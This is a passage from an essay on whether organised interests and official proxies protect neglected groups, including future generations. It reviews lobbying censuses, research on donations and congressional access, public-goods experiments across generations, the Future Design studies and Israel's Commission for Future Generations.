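For *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012), Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady used a directory of Washington representatives to build a census of the organisations that try to influence federal policy. Schlozman's *Louder Chorus — Same Accent* summarises the results for 1991 to 2011. The number of organisations more than doubled and grew faster than the population and the economy, but the mix hardly changed. Business interests were a majority in every year. Organisations for the less privileged never made up more than 3 per cent of the total. Public-interest groups and identity groups (which represent people by race or gender, for example) together never reached 10 per cent.

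According to the Catholic magazine America, the book also finds that business accounted for about 72 per cent of lobbying spending, and that groups for corporations outnumbered groups for labour unions by nearly 50 to 1. Schlozman reports that the listed organisations spent $3.33 billion on lobbying in 2010–2011, about 60 per cent more than the inflation-adjusted $2.07 billion of a decade earlier.

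These figures show that organised groups do not mirror the population, but that does only limited damage to Lindblom's claim, which requires just one watchdog for each interest. A contributor to Boston Review put the number of organisations active in national politics in 2006 at nearly 14,000, so even a 3 per cent share would be about 420 organisations. The business majority includes bodies such as the American Peanut Council and the National RV Dealers Association, which mostly work on narrow questions that nobody else follows, so a hundred of them may cover fewer interests than one large environmental group.

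The census does contain something closer to a real gap. According to the passage that America quotes, people who receive means-tested benefits (those limited to people with low incomes) hardly ever lobby on their own behalf, and unskilled workers never do. Other people may still lobby for them, and a federal agency may look after them. Lindblom counted agencies as watchdogs, although they don't appear in a directory of people who lobby agencies. But these workers depend on a proxy even though they are alive, can vote and live in the country whose policy is at stake.

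### Who pays for the watchdogs

Olson's argument predicts that people with a small stake in a large common cause will rarely contribute to defending it. Yet by 1980 Washington had many groups that seemed to contradict this prediction. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker 1983) describes them as surviving even though political scientists could not explain how.

To find the explanation, Walker sent a questionnaire to 913 national associations that were open to members and concerned with public policy, and got 564 usable replies. About four-fifths drew their members from particular occupations or industries. The rest, which he called citizen groups, admitted anyone and mostly promoted a cause. Citizen groups got their money from very different sources than trade and professional associations in the profit-making sector did.

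| | Profit-sector groups | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Had outside financial help to start | 34% | 89% |
| Average share of 1980 revenue from dues, publications and conferences | 89% | 47% |
| Average share of 1980 revenue from outside gifts and grants | 3% | 43% |

The members-only benefits that Olson described explain the growth of a few very large groups. The two linked associations for retired people in the survey grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, largely through insurance, discounts and tours. But only about 15 per cent of citizen groups offered insurance, and insurance commissions and services to individuals brought in around 1 per cent of their revenue. Most had found a patron instead. Among citizen groups that began after 1945, 68 per cent started with gifts from individuals, 39 per cent with foundation grants, 23 per cent with help from other associations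 and 10 per cent with government money. Individuals were also the patrons most willing to back an untested organiser, while government agencies usually waited until a group had a track record.

Profit-sector groups are less self-reliant than their column suggests. Many trade associations charge big firms far more than small ones, so a few members in effect act as patrons. Walker notes that in the 1940s about 5 per cent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers supplied half its funds.

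Sometimes the government acted before most of the watchdogs existed. Of the 46 groups for elderly people in the survey, more than half dated from after 1965, when Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Officials who run a new programme want an organised constituency that they can deal with and that will defend the programme's budget. This reverses the order in Lindblom's account, where groups form freely and agencies respond to them, but it supports his later view that a government can strengthen the groups that represent a neglected interest.

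Patronage solves Olson's problem because the beneficiaries don't have to contribute anything, so in principle it can produce a watchdog for people who cannot join or pay, including people not yet born. But whether an interest gets a watchdog this way depends on what patrons care about. Walker describes an effort to organise American college students in the 1960s that failed largely because no patron would back it. Students for a Democratic Society had more than 20,000 paying members in 1966, but its main income was grants from the car workers' union. When the group became too radical and the union stopped paying, its staff and central organisation collapsed almost at once. A hostile government can do similar damage to many groups. Walker thought the Reagan administration was trying to weaken its opponents by cutting grants, raising postal rates and challenging groups' non-profit status.

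The survey reached only groups that still existed in 1980. Citizen groups probably dissolve sooner than trade associations, so its finding that half of the citizen groups had appeared since 1960 may partly reflect the absence of older groups. A separate count suggests that the growth was real. *The Encyclopedia of Associations* listed approximately 6,500 national associations in 1958 and almost 23,000 in 1990, according to The American Prospect, though many of these have nothing to do with policy. The finding about patrons has no similar check. Causes whose supporters sought a patron and never found one don't appear in either source, so the 89 per cent shows how citizen groups survive but doesn't measure how often causes without money fail.

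Walker also left out unions, individual companies, public-interest law firms and groups that worked only within a state. He printed a response rate of 64.8 per cent, but 564 replies from 913 groups make 61.8 per cent. Neither of these smaller problems changes the main contrast, which is very large. A later article, *Resources and Agendas* (2021), still starts from his conclusion that interests get organised if they have a ready-made membership to draw on or can find patronage or other resources.

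### Whom the groups speak for

A patron who pays for a group may also shape it. In Walker's survey, 46 per cent of the groups with government funding wanted more public services and regulation. Of the groups without it, 21 per cent wanted more and 62 per cent wanted less. Walker took this as circumstantial evidence that agencies choose groups that already sympathise with them. Groups may also adjust their opinions to keep a grant, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a patron's approval is little evidence that the people the group speaks for would agree with it.

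Having members doesn't guarantee that a group will serve them all equally either, because some members count for more than others. For her book *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 national organisations representing women, racial minorities and people on low incomes, and interviewed officers at forty of them, to find out what happens to people with more than one disadvantage, such as poor women. In *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?*, she reports that groups gave priority to issues affecting their better-off members, even when those issues touched fewer people. Women's organisations were more active on affirmative action in higher education than on welfare reform. Groups rarely went to court, but did so more often for advantaged subgroups. They also put less effort into coalitions on behalf of the disadvantaged, although a coalition is an obvious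 way to help people who fall between two organisations.

*Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (Strolovitch 2006) finds that the groups were substantially less active on behalf of their disadvantaged members, despite what its abstract describes as sincere desires to represent them. To correct this, some groups reserved places on boards and staff for people from neglected subgroups, kept close ties with local organisations that knew those subgroups better, or adopted rules that put the subgroups' issues on the agenda. Strolovitch calls these practices affirmative advocacy and considers them a partial corrective.

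Her evidence comes largely from what officers told her about their own organisations. If they exaggerated their work for the worst-off, which seems more likely than the reverse, the true neglect is greater than she measured. Later research has not overturned the finding. *Intersectional Advocacy and Activism in Time and Under Stress*, a conference abstract by Strolovitch, cites about twenty works, the latest from 2025, as showing the same pattern in organisations and movements for marginalised people. The list is not a systematic review, but the pattern evidently isn't limited to one survey.

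The finding also means that the 3 per cent of organisations in the census that represent the less privileged don't represent all of them equally. A directory can therefore list a watchdog for women even though poor women have very little protection. A rival leader who tries to organise poor women will need a patron, because they don't have the money to fund the work themselves. This makes it harder for them to gain an alternative through the competition for followers that Lindblom expected.

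### Who prevails

Diffuse interests sometimes win. Jeffrey Berry's *The New Liberalism* (1999) examined 205 issues on which Congress held hearings in 1963, 1979 and 1991. By 1991, citizen groups had become far more prominent than their numbers or budgets would suggest, and they had helped move Congress towards issues such as the environment and consumer protection. Berry also found that the successful groups spoke mainly for the concerns of middle-class liberals, and that economic inequality received less attention as those concerns rose.

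Gunnar Trumbull, in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), compared consumer policy in Europe and the United States and argued that Olson had the politics partly backwards. An industry is easy to organise, but the public suspects its motives, so it needs allies, such as activists and officials, who can plausibly claim to serve everyone. Diffuse interests therefore tend to win through coalitions, which sometimes include part of an industry. Lindblom had said much the same in 1961 about groups that lack influence and find an ally who has some. Trumbull's historical comparison is better evidence of how such victories happen than of how often they do.

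Small groups find it harder to be heard than large ones. Strolovitch and Grossmann note in The American Prospect that a few big, established public-interest organisations get most of the chances to appear in the media and testify before committees. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they had been working on and followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years. On most of them, policy did not change at all. The resources on each side were only weakly related to the outcome, partly because rich and poor organisations often worked on the same side.

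The tendency Baumgartner found for policy to stay the same helps some watchdogs much more than others. A group that wants to keep an existing safeguard needs only to prevent agreement and will probably succeed, while a group that wants a new safeguard will probably fail. Watchdogs for a danger that no law yet covers are in the weaker position, because the status quo is to do nothing. Existing policy also reflects the victories of earlier lobbies, so money could have a strong effect over forty years even though it is only weakly linked to policy change over four.

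*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, measures influence more directly. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. The preferences of affluent people and the positions of interest groups both predicted the outcome, but the preferences of middle-income people had almost no effect once the other two were accounted for. The groups did not represent ordinary citizens either, since their combined position was nearly unrelated to what the average citizen wanted.

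Several political scientists disputed how much this shows. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same proposals in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about nine in ten of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical test was prone to greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens. Peter Enns (2015) pointed out that if two groups usually want the same thing, the weaker one will usually get it, whichever group caused the decision.

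The critics are more convincing on the headline claim that average citizens have no influence. A 53 to 47 split on 185 proposals is not oligarchy, at least if each proposal counts equally. But Enns's point gives less reason to think that average citizens have a watchdog. People who get what they want because richer people also want it have no protection of their own, which will become clear when the two groups' interests diverge. An observer can't tell whether people have their own protection by looking at how often they get what they want.

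Business has a clearer advantage on regulations that get little public attention. Federal agencies must publish most draft regulations and invite comments before they issue the final version. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) read about 1,700 comments on forty fairly obscure rules and compared the drafts with the final texts. Business sent more than half of the comments, and agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted. Companies may have sent better technical information, which an honest regulator ought to use. Even so, Lindblom's 1959 argument relied on agencies responding to pressure, and most of the pressure on these rules came from business.

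This is consistent with Baumgartner's finding that resources matter little, because the lobbyists he studied mostly worked on issues where somebody was lobbying on the other side. An obscure rule may attract lobbying only from the industry it governs, and then even a modest effort can succeed.

### Paying before the disaster

A watchdog that wants to prevent harm needs somebody in power to spend money or political capital before the harm occurs. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines whether American voters reward presidents for doing so. Natural disasters suit the question because they strike more or less at random and federal accounts separate relief spending from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences.

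They began with what preparedness is worth. Using county records of disaster damage, they estimated that spending 1 per cent more on preparedness over two presidential election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was

0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million.

One per cent of preparedness spending over two cycles was about $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by this cost gives $7.37 of damage avoided within a single cycle for each dollar spent.

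A levee lasts longer than four years, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles. They assumed annual interest of 4 per cent and annual wear of 6 per cent, which over four years come to about 17 and 26 per cent. Each further cycle therefore shrinks the value of the saving by a factor of 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47. They discounted the first cycle as well, so the series runs

$5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 + … ≈ $15.

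The $15 figure is well known but imprecise. The standard error on the 0.105 is 0.042, so a conventional 95 per cent interval for the total runs from roughly $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, presumably the more urgent ones, so the next dollar would probably achieve less. Even the low end would be a good investment, yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

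For the voting analysis, Healy and Malhotra used county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points. They calculated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They detected no gain from preparedness spending.

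Impatience doesn't seem to explain this, since voters responded about as much to relief over three years as to relief in the final year alone. They rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward it if the money went to them directly.

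Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters care only about disaster relief, not prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election returns show what voters reward, not what they prefer. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first sample, 69 per cent said prevention should take priority and 20 per cent said relief should. Majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted government also put prevention first. Support fell only slightly after people read arguments for the other side, and respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. Because survey answers may not match votes, they also checked real ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that these passed as often as other measures.

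Both findings can be true. People in the survey were told what prevention was and who had paid for it, and a ballot measure presents the question to every voter. In an ordinary election, a voter whose house has not flooded may not know that a levee is the reason. Politicians may be misinformed too. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If this explanation is right, much of a prevention watchdog's work is telling voters what officials have done and telling officials what voters want, which is easier than changing anyone's values. However, the survey sample was not random, and such a watchdog would have to close the gap between what informed people say and what uninformed people do.

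Public attention after a disaster doesn't last long enough to replace a watchdog. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, Healy and Malhotra report, only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed a little, but hardly enough to explain such a large fall. An earlier federal scheme, Project Impact, gave grants to local partnerships to make preparedness more visible. The president's party did 1.9 points better in the places it covered, though other differences between those places and the rest could explain that. The next administration cancelled the scheme on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where it was credited with limiting the damage.

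### Interests that leave no record

All these studies rely on records, such as directory entries, issues that lobbyists mentioned, comments on draft rules or questions that pollsters thought worth asking. An interest that nobody has voiced leaves no such record. It doesn't lower any percentage in the Washington census, and it can't be counted as a loss in Baumgartner's 98 contests or Gilens and Page's 1,779, because nobody proposed the policy that would have protected it. Counting therefore makes the system look more complete than it is, and the counts alone can't show by how much.

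A researcher can do better by starting with people or dangers and then looking for the watchdog. Strolovitch did this when she asked women's groups about welfare reform and found comparatively little activity. Morone and Woodhouse's comparison of health hazards likewise found that indoor radon was neglected. But both methods work only if a researcher has already thought of the neglected interest, and by then at least one person is paying attention to it.

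Rare disasters pose a related problem for studies of timing. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness in dollars because 95 per cent of their county records included at least one damaging event in the three years before an election. For a disaster that has never happened, researchers have no damage records from which to estimate what a dollar of prevention saves, and no earlier election in which to check whether voters reward prevention.

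## Experiments on whether people present protect people absent

An experimenter can test whether a defender helps a neglected interest by running the same decision with and without one. Voting records and lists of lobbyists can't show what would have happened if a neglected interest had been defended. The experimenter can also simulate absent people by having groups choose in sequence, so that each group's choice determines how much money is left for the next.

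### A pool that can run out

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) introduced the intergenerational goods game. According to Evonomics, the players were short-term workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Five players form a generation and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If together they take no more than 50, the pool refills to 100 for the next generation. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game lasts five generations on average. Players gain nothing by holding back, because later players cannot repay them.

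When players decided alone, 68 per cent took no more than 10 units, a fair share of the 50. Yet of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only 4 still had a pool. Two pools reached the third generation and none reached the fourth.

Hauser and colleagues then had other groups vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and all of them received the median. All 20 pools survived to the end of their games.

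An example shows why the voting rule matters so much. Suppose a cooperative player always chooses 10 and a selfish player always chooses 20.

| Choices | Total if each decides alone | Median | Total under the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 20 | 60 (pool lost) | 10 | 50 (pool refills) |
| 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 | 70 (pool lost) | 10 | 50 (pool refills) |
| 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 | 80 (pool lost) | 20 | 100 (pool lost) |

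Without a vote, one selfish player can ruin the pool. The other four could save it by taking only 7.5 units each, but they would have to guess that this was necessary. With a vote, it takes three selfish players to ruin the pool.

If each player independently cooperates with probability 0.68, all five cooperate about 15 per cent of the time (0.68⁵), and at least three do about 81 per cent of the time. Changing the rule would therefore save most pools even if nobody became more generous. But players did become more generous. When they voted, 88 per cent proposed 10 or fewer, which raises the chance of a cooperative majority to nearly 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues' explanation is that many people will make a sacrifice for later generations if they know that others will too, and a binding vote gives them that assurance.

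The vote has to bind everyone to protect the pool reliably. In another treatment, three players followed the median of their own three votes while the other two took whatever they liked. In one of these groups, the voters took 10 each and the free players took 20 and 6, a total of 56, which destroyed the pool. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate 10,000 pools over fifteen generations. Only 1.5 per cent survived when the vote bound three players, compared with 84 per cent when it bound all five.

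Voting also worked less well when people had to give up more to preserve the pool. The chance that a generation preserved its pool fell by about 15 percentage points for each 10-unit drop in the threshold, and by about 5 points for each 10-point drop in the chance that another generation would follow.

The players who decided alone could not argue, bargain or obstruct one another. They had only what Lindblom called atomistic adjustment, so the result is limited evidence that planning, here a binding vote, works better than mutual adjustment in general. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, came closer to his strategic form. Their players contributed to a good that only later generations would enjoy, and members of the same generation could punish each other. Groups were unlikely to contribute enough without punishment,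 and the power to punish only partly sustained contributions. Mutual pressure among people who are present can therefore give some help to people who are absent, but the games differ too much to show how much less it helps than a vote.

### How far goodwill extends

Median voting lets a majority who want to protect later generations overrule the minority, but it doesn't protect those generations if most voters are indifferent to them. Players who cared only about their own pay would all vote for 20 units.

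Two studies in *Voting and (im)moral behavior* found no evidence that voting makes people less considerate, though it conceivably could, since each voter can blame the rest. In one of them, groups of five could take money for themselves out of a donation to charity.

Which group the future people belong to makes more difference. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two experiments on whether people would give up money for future members of their own group or of another. One, with 1,393 participants, used groups the researchers had created. The other, with 1,781, used Japanese and Chinese nationality. In both, people made more sustainable choices when future members of their own group would benefit and more selfish ones when outsiders would. Future foreigners are at a disadvantage both because they live later and because they are outsiders,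 and a national vote could leave them unprotected even in a country that cares about its own descendants.

In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool themselves. These players cooperated more, except when they also heard a recording of people chatting. The researchers suspect that the noise made the population seem larger and the players' own chance of benefiting smaller. If so, some apparent concern for the future is concern for oneself, and it will not extend to people born after everyone present has died.

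Real decisions are also harder than these games because people have to discover where the threshold lies, and companies may pay to persuade them that a harmful level is safe. Hauser's players all knew that taking 51 units would destroy the pool.

### A negotiator for later groups

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested a proxy directly in *Negotiating with the future*. They divided 210 students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan into twelve chains. Each chain had five groups of three that made decisions, followed by a sixth group that only received the consequences.

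Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money among its members. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Choosing A reduced both options for the next group by 900 yen, and no later group could restore the loss. The five groups would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen if they all chose A, and 2,700 yen each if they all chose B. Choosing B instead of A cost a group 900 yen, or 300 yen per member.

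In seven of the chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate on behalf of the groups that followed. This member still received a share of the present group's money, so could earn less by doing the job well. The instructions mentioned groups and subgroups but not generations or sustainability.

Groups with such a negotiator chose B in 21 of 35 cases (60 per cent), and groups without one chose it in 7 of 25 (28 per cent). Kamijo and colleagues report that a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.019), but their test treats the sixty groups as independent, even though each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. A stricter test compares whole chains. Of the 792 ways to pick five of the twelve chains as the ones without a negotiator, 39 (about 5 per cent) would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. The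 effect is therefore probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the published test.

Of the 33 negotiators whose final opinion was clear from the recordings, 10 ended up favouring A, which hurt the people they were supposed to represent. But the negotiators seem to have influenced the rest of their groups. Of the other members, 54 per cent finally favoured B, compared with 28 per cent of the members of groups without a negotiator.

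The negotiator made the most difference in groups where not everyone was "prosocial". Kamijo and colleagues used a questionnaire to identify prosocial participants, who tend to prefer outcomes that are good for everyone and fairly equal. Among groups with at least one member who was not prosocial, 13 of 21 chose B with a negotiator and none of 9 did without one. Among groups whose three members were all prosocial, 8 of 14 chose B with a negotiator and 7 of 16 did without one, a difference too small to mean much. These subgroups are small, but the pattern suggests that a proxy might help where median voting would fail.

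The reason the negotiator helped is less clear. All three members were instructed that someone should speak for later groups, which may have signalled what the professors running the session wanted. Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that Japanese students may have felt strong pressure to comply. A further treatment could test this by asking every group to consider later groups without appointing anyone to speak for them.

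The experiment also provided several things that a real watchdog has to struggle for. The researchers decided whose interests needed a defender, gave that defender a third of the seats, and held the discussion before any harm occurred. This guaranteed three of the five conditions, presence, access and timing, so the experiment tested only loyalty and influence. The defender's opponents were two students who stood to lose 300 yen each. A proxy in a dispute over a power station would face opponents with lawyers and far more at stake.

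### Replications and Future Design

Tatsuyoshi Saijo, an economist who worked with Kamijo on the experiment, gave the name Future Design to a wider programme that brings imaginary future generations into real decisions. He also co-wrote several of the follow-up studies, so it is useful that a team in Taiwan, working without him, has tested the idea and reviewed the research.

Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed people online in 2021 for *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* and obtained 950 valid responses. Half the participants first answered five open questions about the lives of future generations and took on the role of future people. Everyone then compared four possible carbon taxes with Taiwan's existing subsidy for renewable electricity. The exercise raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 per cent. Participants received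 the same small voucher whatever they chose, so the result shows a change in stated opinion but not a willingness to pay the tax.

The technique can also work without a second person. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) used a game in which each participant decided alone in 36 situations, only one of which affected real payments. Some participants first imagined themselves in the next generation and wrote a request to the present one, then returned to their own position and chose. According to Kuo and colleagues' review, they were 15.8 per cent more likely to choose the sustainable option. This makes it more plausible that the effect comes partly from taking the perspective of future people, and not only from the negotiator's arguments.

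Other results are less encouraging. In *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies*, Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) ran the dilemma game in Bangladesh. Kuo and colleagues report that imaginary future generations had a significant effect among rural residents but little among urban ones. The weak urban effect is a serious limitation for a method meant to influence governments, which are mostly based in cities. Kuo and colleagues also cite a study in which the technique failed to make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations, whether these worked on immediate problems such as air pollution or on climate change.

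Another difficulty is that a generation can't bind its successors. According to Kuo and colleagues, Timilsina and others analyzed group discussions and found that people hesitated to choose the sustainable option because a later group might waste what they had saved. A median vote reassures people about others in their own generation, but neither a vote nor a negotiator can reassure them about the next.

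Japanese local governments have tried the method on actual policy. In *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations*, Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues (2017) describe what they call the first attempt at such a deliberation, in a Japanese municipality. Kamijo and colleagues describe district trials in which some residents play the future generation, others represent the present one, and the two sides negotiate a plan for the area. These proxies for future people hold the role only during the exercise, whereas some governments have created permanent offices for the purpose.

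Kuo and colleagues' review reports that participants who took the future role in municipal water planning produced markedly different visions for 2050 and became more aware of a coming crisis. In a large survey, taking the future perspective also made people more willing to accept higher water rates, especially if they were pessimistic about the future. These results are promising because water pipes are a real expense that a town can leave to its successors. But the studies measured visions and opinions, and a town can endorse a far-sighted plan and still postpone replacing its pipes. A better test would randomly assign towns to use the method and compare their spending ten years later.

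### Getting a meeting

Negotiators in laboratory experiments are included from the start, but most watchdogs have to ask for access. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donating money affects who gets it. Records alone can't settle this, because donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them and might have met them anyway.

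In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaigning organisation CREDO Action was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, who had not yet sponsored the bill, to ask for a meeting. In each district, around a dozen CREDO members had agreed to attend, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into groups of three with similar representatives and randomly chose one office from each group. CREDO called the visitors "local campaign donors" in its emails to the chosen offices and "local constituents" in its emails to the others. The emails differed only in these few words, and neither version included a claim that the visitors had given money to that particular representative.

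| Most senior person offered | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The difference in the last row could easily be chance. (The article's text gives 56.7 and 51.6 per cent as the shares that got a meeting, but its table shows that these are the shares that did not.) Donors had an advantage in whom they met, since visitors described as constituents mostly saw junior or local staff, who have less say over policy. Someone counting only meetings would have missed this and concluded that the two groups had roughly equal access.

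The percentages rest on few cases. Eight offices offered donors a meeting with the representative or chief of staff, and three offered constituents the same. Kalla and Broockman calculated that chance would produce a gap this large less than 1 per cent of the time, so the direction is fairly secure, but the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than five to one. Earlier research on donations and access had often found no effect, and Kalla and Broockman cite *A Foot in the Door* (2000), an experiment by Michelle Chin, Jon Bond and Nehemia Geva, among the null findings. Their own experiment involved one organisation, one bill and one party.

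Staff may have hoped for a donation, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue. These motives differ morally, but any of them would put a group without donors at a disadvantage. That matters for poor people, whom the Washington census found to have little representation, but less for a watchdog with a wealthy patron, who can donate even if the people it defends have no money.

Better access did not visibly change policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the experiment, the same share in both groups, and the House never voted on it. With so few cosponsors, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect on support. Gilens and Page's finding that affluent people's preferences predict policy is consistent with access mattering, but it doesn't show that meetings are the reason.

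All the visitors lived in the representative's district and could vote there, whatever the email called them. Even so, those described only as constituents reached a senior official in about one office in eighteen. A group speaking for people in another country, or for people not yet born, could not promise any votes from the people it represents.

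## Case histories of official representatives for future people

Future people depend entirely on proxies, and Lindblom's theory allows them two kinds. Living people who care about future people can lobby on their behalf, or a parliament can create an office to represent them. Israel, Hungary, Wales and Malta have created such offices. The Israeli and Hungarian offices could delay decisions, but neither kept that power for much more than five years.

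### Living people who care about the future

Parents and grandparents are the most numerous of these proxies, but they care mainly about their own families. In *Representing future generations* (2010), the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out that many policies now have their largest effects a century or more later, when family ties are weak. By then a country's citizens may also descend from people who now live elsewhere.

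Environmental groups are better organised, but they focus on one part of what future people will need and disagree even about that. One group may oppose nuclear power because it leaves radioactive waste, while another supports it because it limits climate change.

Longtermist organisations hold that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present, and many of them concentrate on disasters that could end civilisation or permanently damage it. Researchers who study such disasters have also proposed changes to government. In *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (2018), Jones, O'Brien and Ryan called for a cross-party parliamentary group on future generations, an expert panel, and a law requiring the explanatory note on every government bill to set out the bill's long-term risks. In the longer term, they wanted a formal select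 committee.

These proxies can reach very different conclusions about the same policy. Economists who advise governments usually count a later benefit for less than an equal benefit today. At 3 per cent a year, £1 million of damage in 200 years counts as

£1,000,000 ÷ 1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ £2,700.

Most longtermists don't give people's welfare less weight merely because those people will live later, so they would spend far more to prevent the damage. People who will live in the 2220s can't tell us now which calculation they prefer.

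Thompson thinks pluralism is inevitably biased towards the present because it adds up the demands of existing citizens. Lindblom could reply that existing citizens also make demands on behalf of others. Thompson answers that the current generation then protects future people only as far as it happens to care about them. Longtermist groups depend in this way on living donors, who may lose interest.

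### Acting for people who cannot object

Future people can't authorise or dismiss a proxy, and the proxy also faces the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a government has to choose between cheap coal and more expensive clean energy. Its choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or so, different people will exist than if it had chosen otherwise. If it chose coal, the people born into the damaged world can't say that clean energy would have been better for them, because then they would never have been born. A proxy therefore can't easily claim to protect particular people from harm, and has to defend a more general aim, such as that whoever is alive in 2150 should be able to live well.

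Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, defends official representatives against this objection and against the complaint that nobody knows what future people will want. Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, thinks that the non-identity problem matters little in practical politics, where people argue about who should judge the interests of future generations. He is more troubled by the habit of treating them as a single client. Any policy will help some of them more than others, and a commissioner who considers only the total benefit may accept a future in which some people live appalling lives.

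Thompson would give the proxy a narrower job. Under what he calls democratic trusteeship, the living protect their successors' ability to govern themselves and don't try to guess their tastes. In the less demanding version, the living must leave future citizens at least as much capacity for collective decisions as they have themselves, and in the more demanding version they must increase that capacity as far as they can without reducing their own. Under either version, a trustee has a clear reason to oppose anything that would end self-government, but not much help with a dispute over a coastline, unless losing the coast would make people less able to decide things together.

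Thompson also examined proposals for reserved seats in parliament. Andrew Dobson, a British political theorist, suggested that members of environmental groups elect a few representatives for the future. Thompson objected that this would give those members two votes and everybody else one. Kristian Ekeli, a Norwegian philosopher, proposed giving every citizen a second vote for special representatives who could delay bills. The government would then have to decide which parties were genuinely devoted to the future, and that would restrict free association.

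Thompson preferred an independent body modelled loosely on the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who could, on behalf of the plebeians, veto laws and force the legislature to consider the tribunes' own proposals. He acknowledged that the plebeians, unlike future people, existed. They also elected their tribunes, which future people can't do. He hoped that a well-defined role could partly replace elections, because people often take on the attitudes their role demands. The modern offices are a test of this hope, although none is limited to protecting democracy.

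### Israel's Commission for Future Generations

Yosef Lapid, a member of a small liberal party, proposed an Israeli commission in October 2000, and the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed the law in March 2001. An archived booklet by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016) includes a translation. The law listed twelve fields, among them the environment, health, the economy, science and technology. It gave the commissioner a place in the ordinary work of parliament:

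1. Knesset staff sent the commissioner every bill.
2. The commissioner told the Speaker which bills had particular relevance for future generations.
3. The chair of the committee handling such a bill had to invite the commissioner and allow reasonable time to gather data and prepare an opinion.
4. Members received a summary of that opinion with the bill.

The third step let the commissioner delay a bill, which was most useful when the bill had a deadline. The commissioner could also demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state enterprises, although a minister could withhold them to protect national security, foreign relations or public safety.

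The Speaker appointed Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had advised a Knesset committee on legislation, for a five-year term. Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, report that he had at most four staff and about €400,000 a year. He and his staff worked on 273 issues and launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 (56 per cent) succeeded, but nobody knows how many of the 93 would have passed without him. His successes include an air pollution law and measures against childhood obesity.

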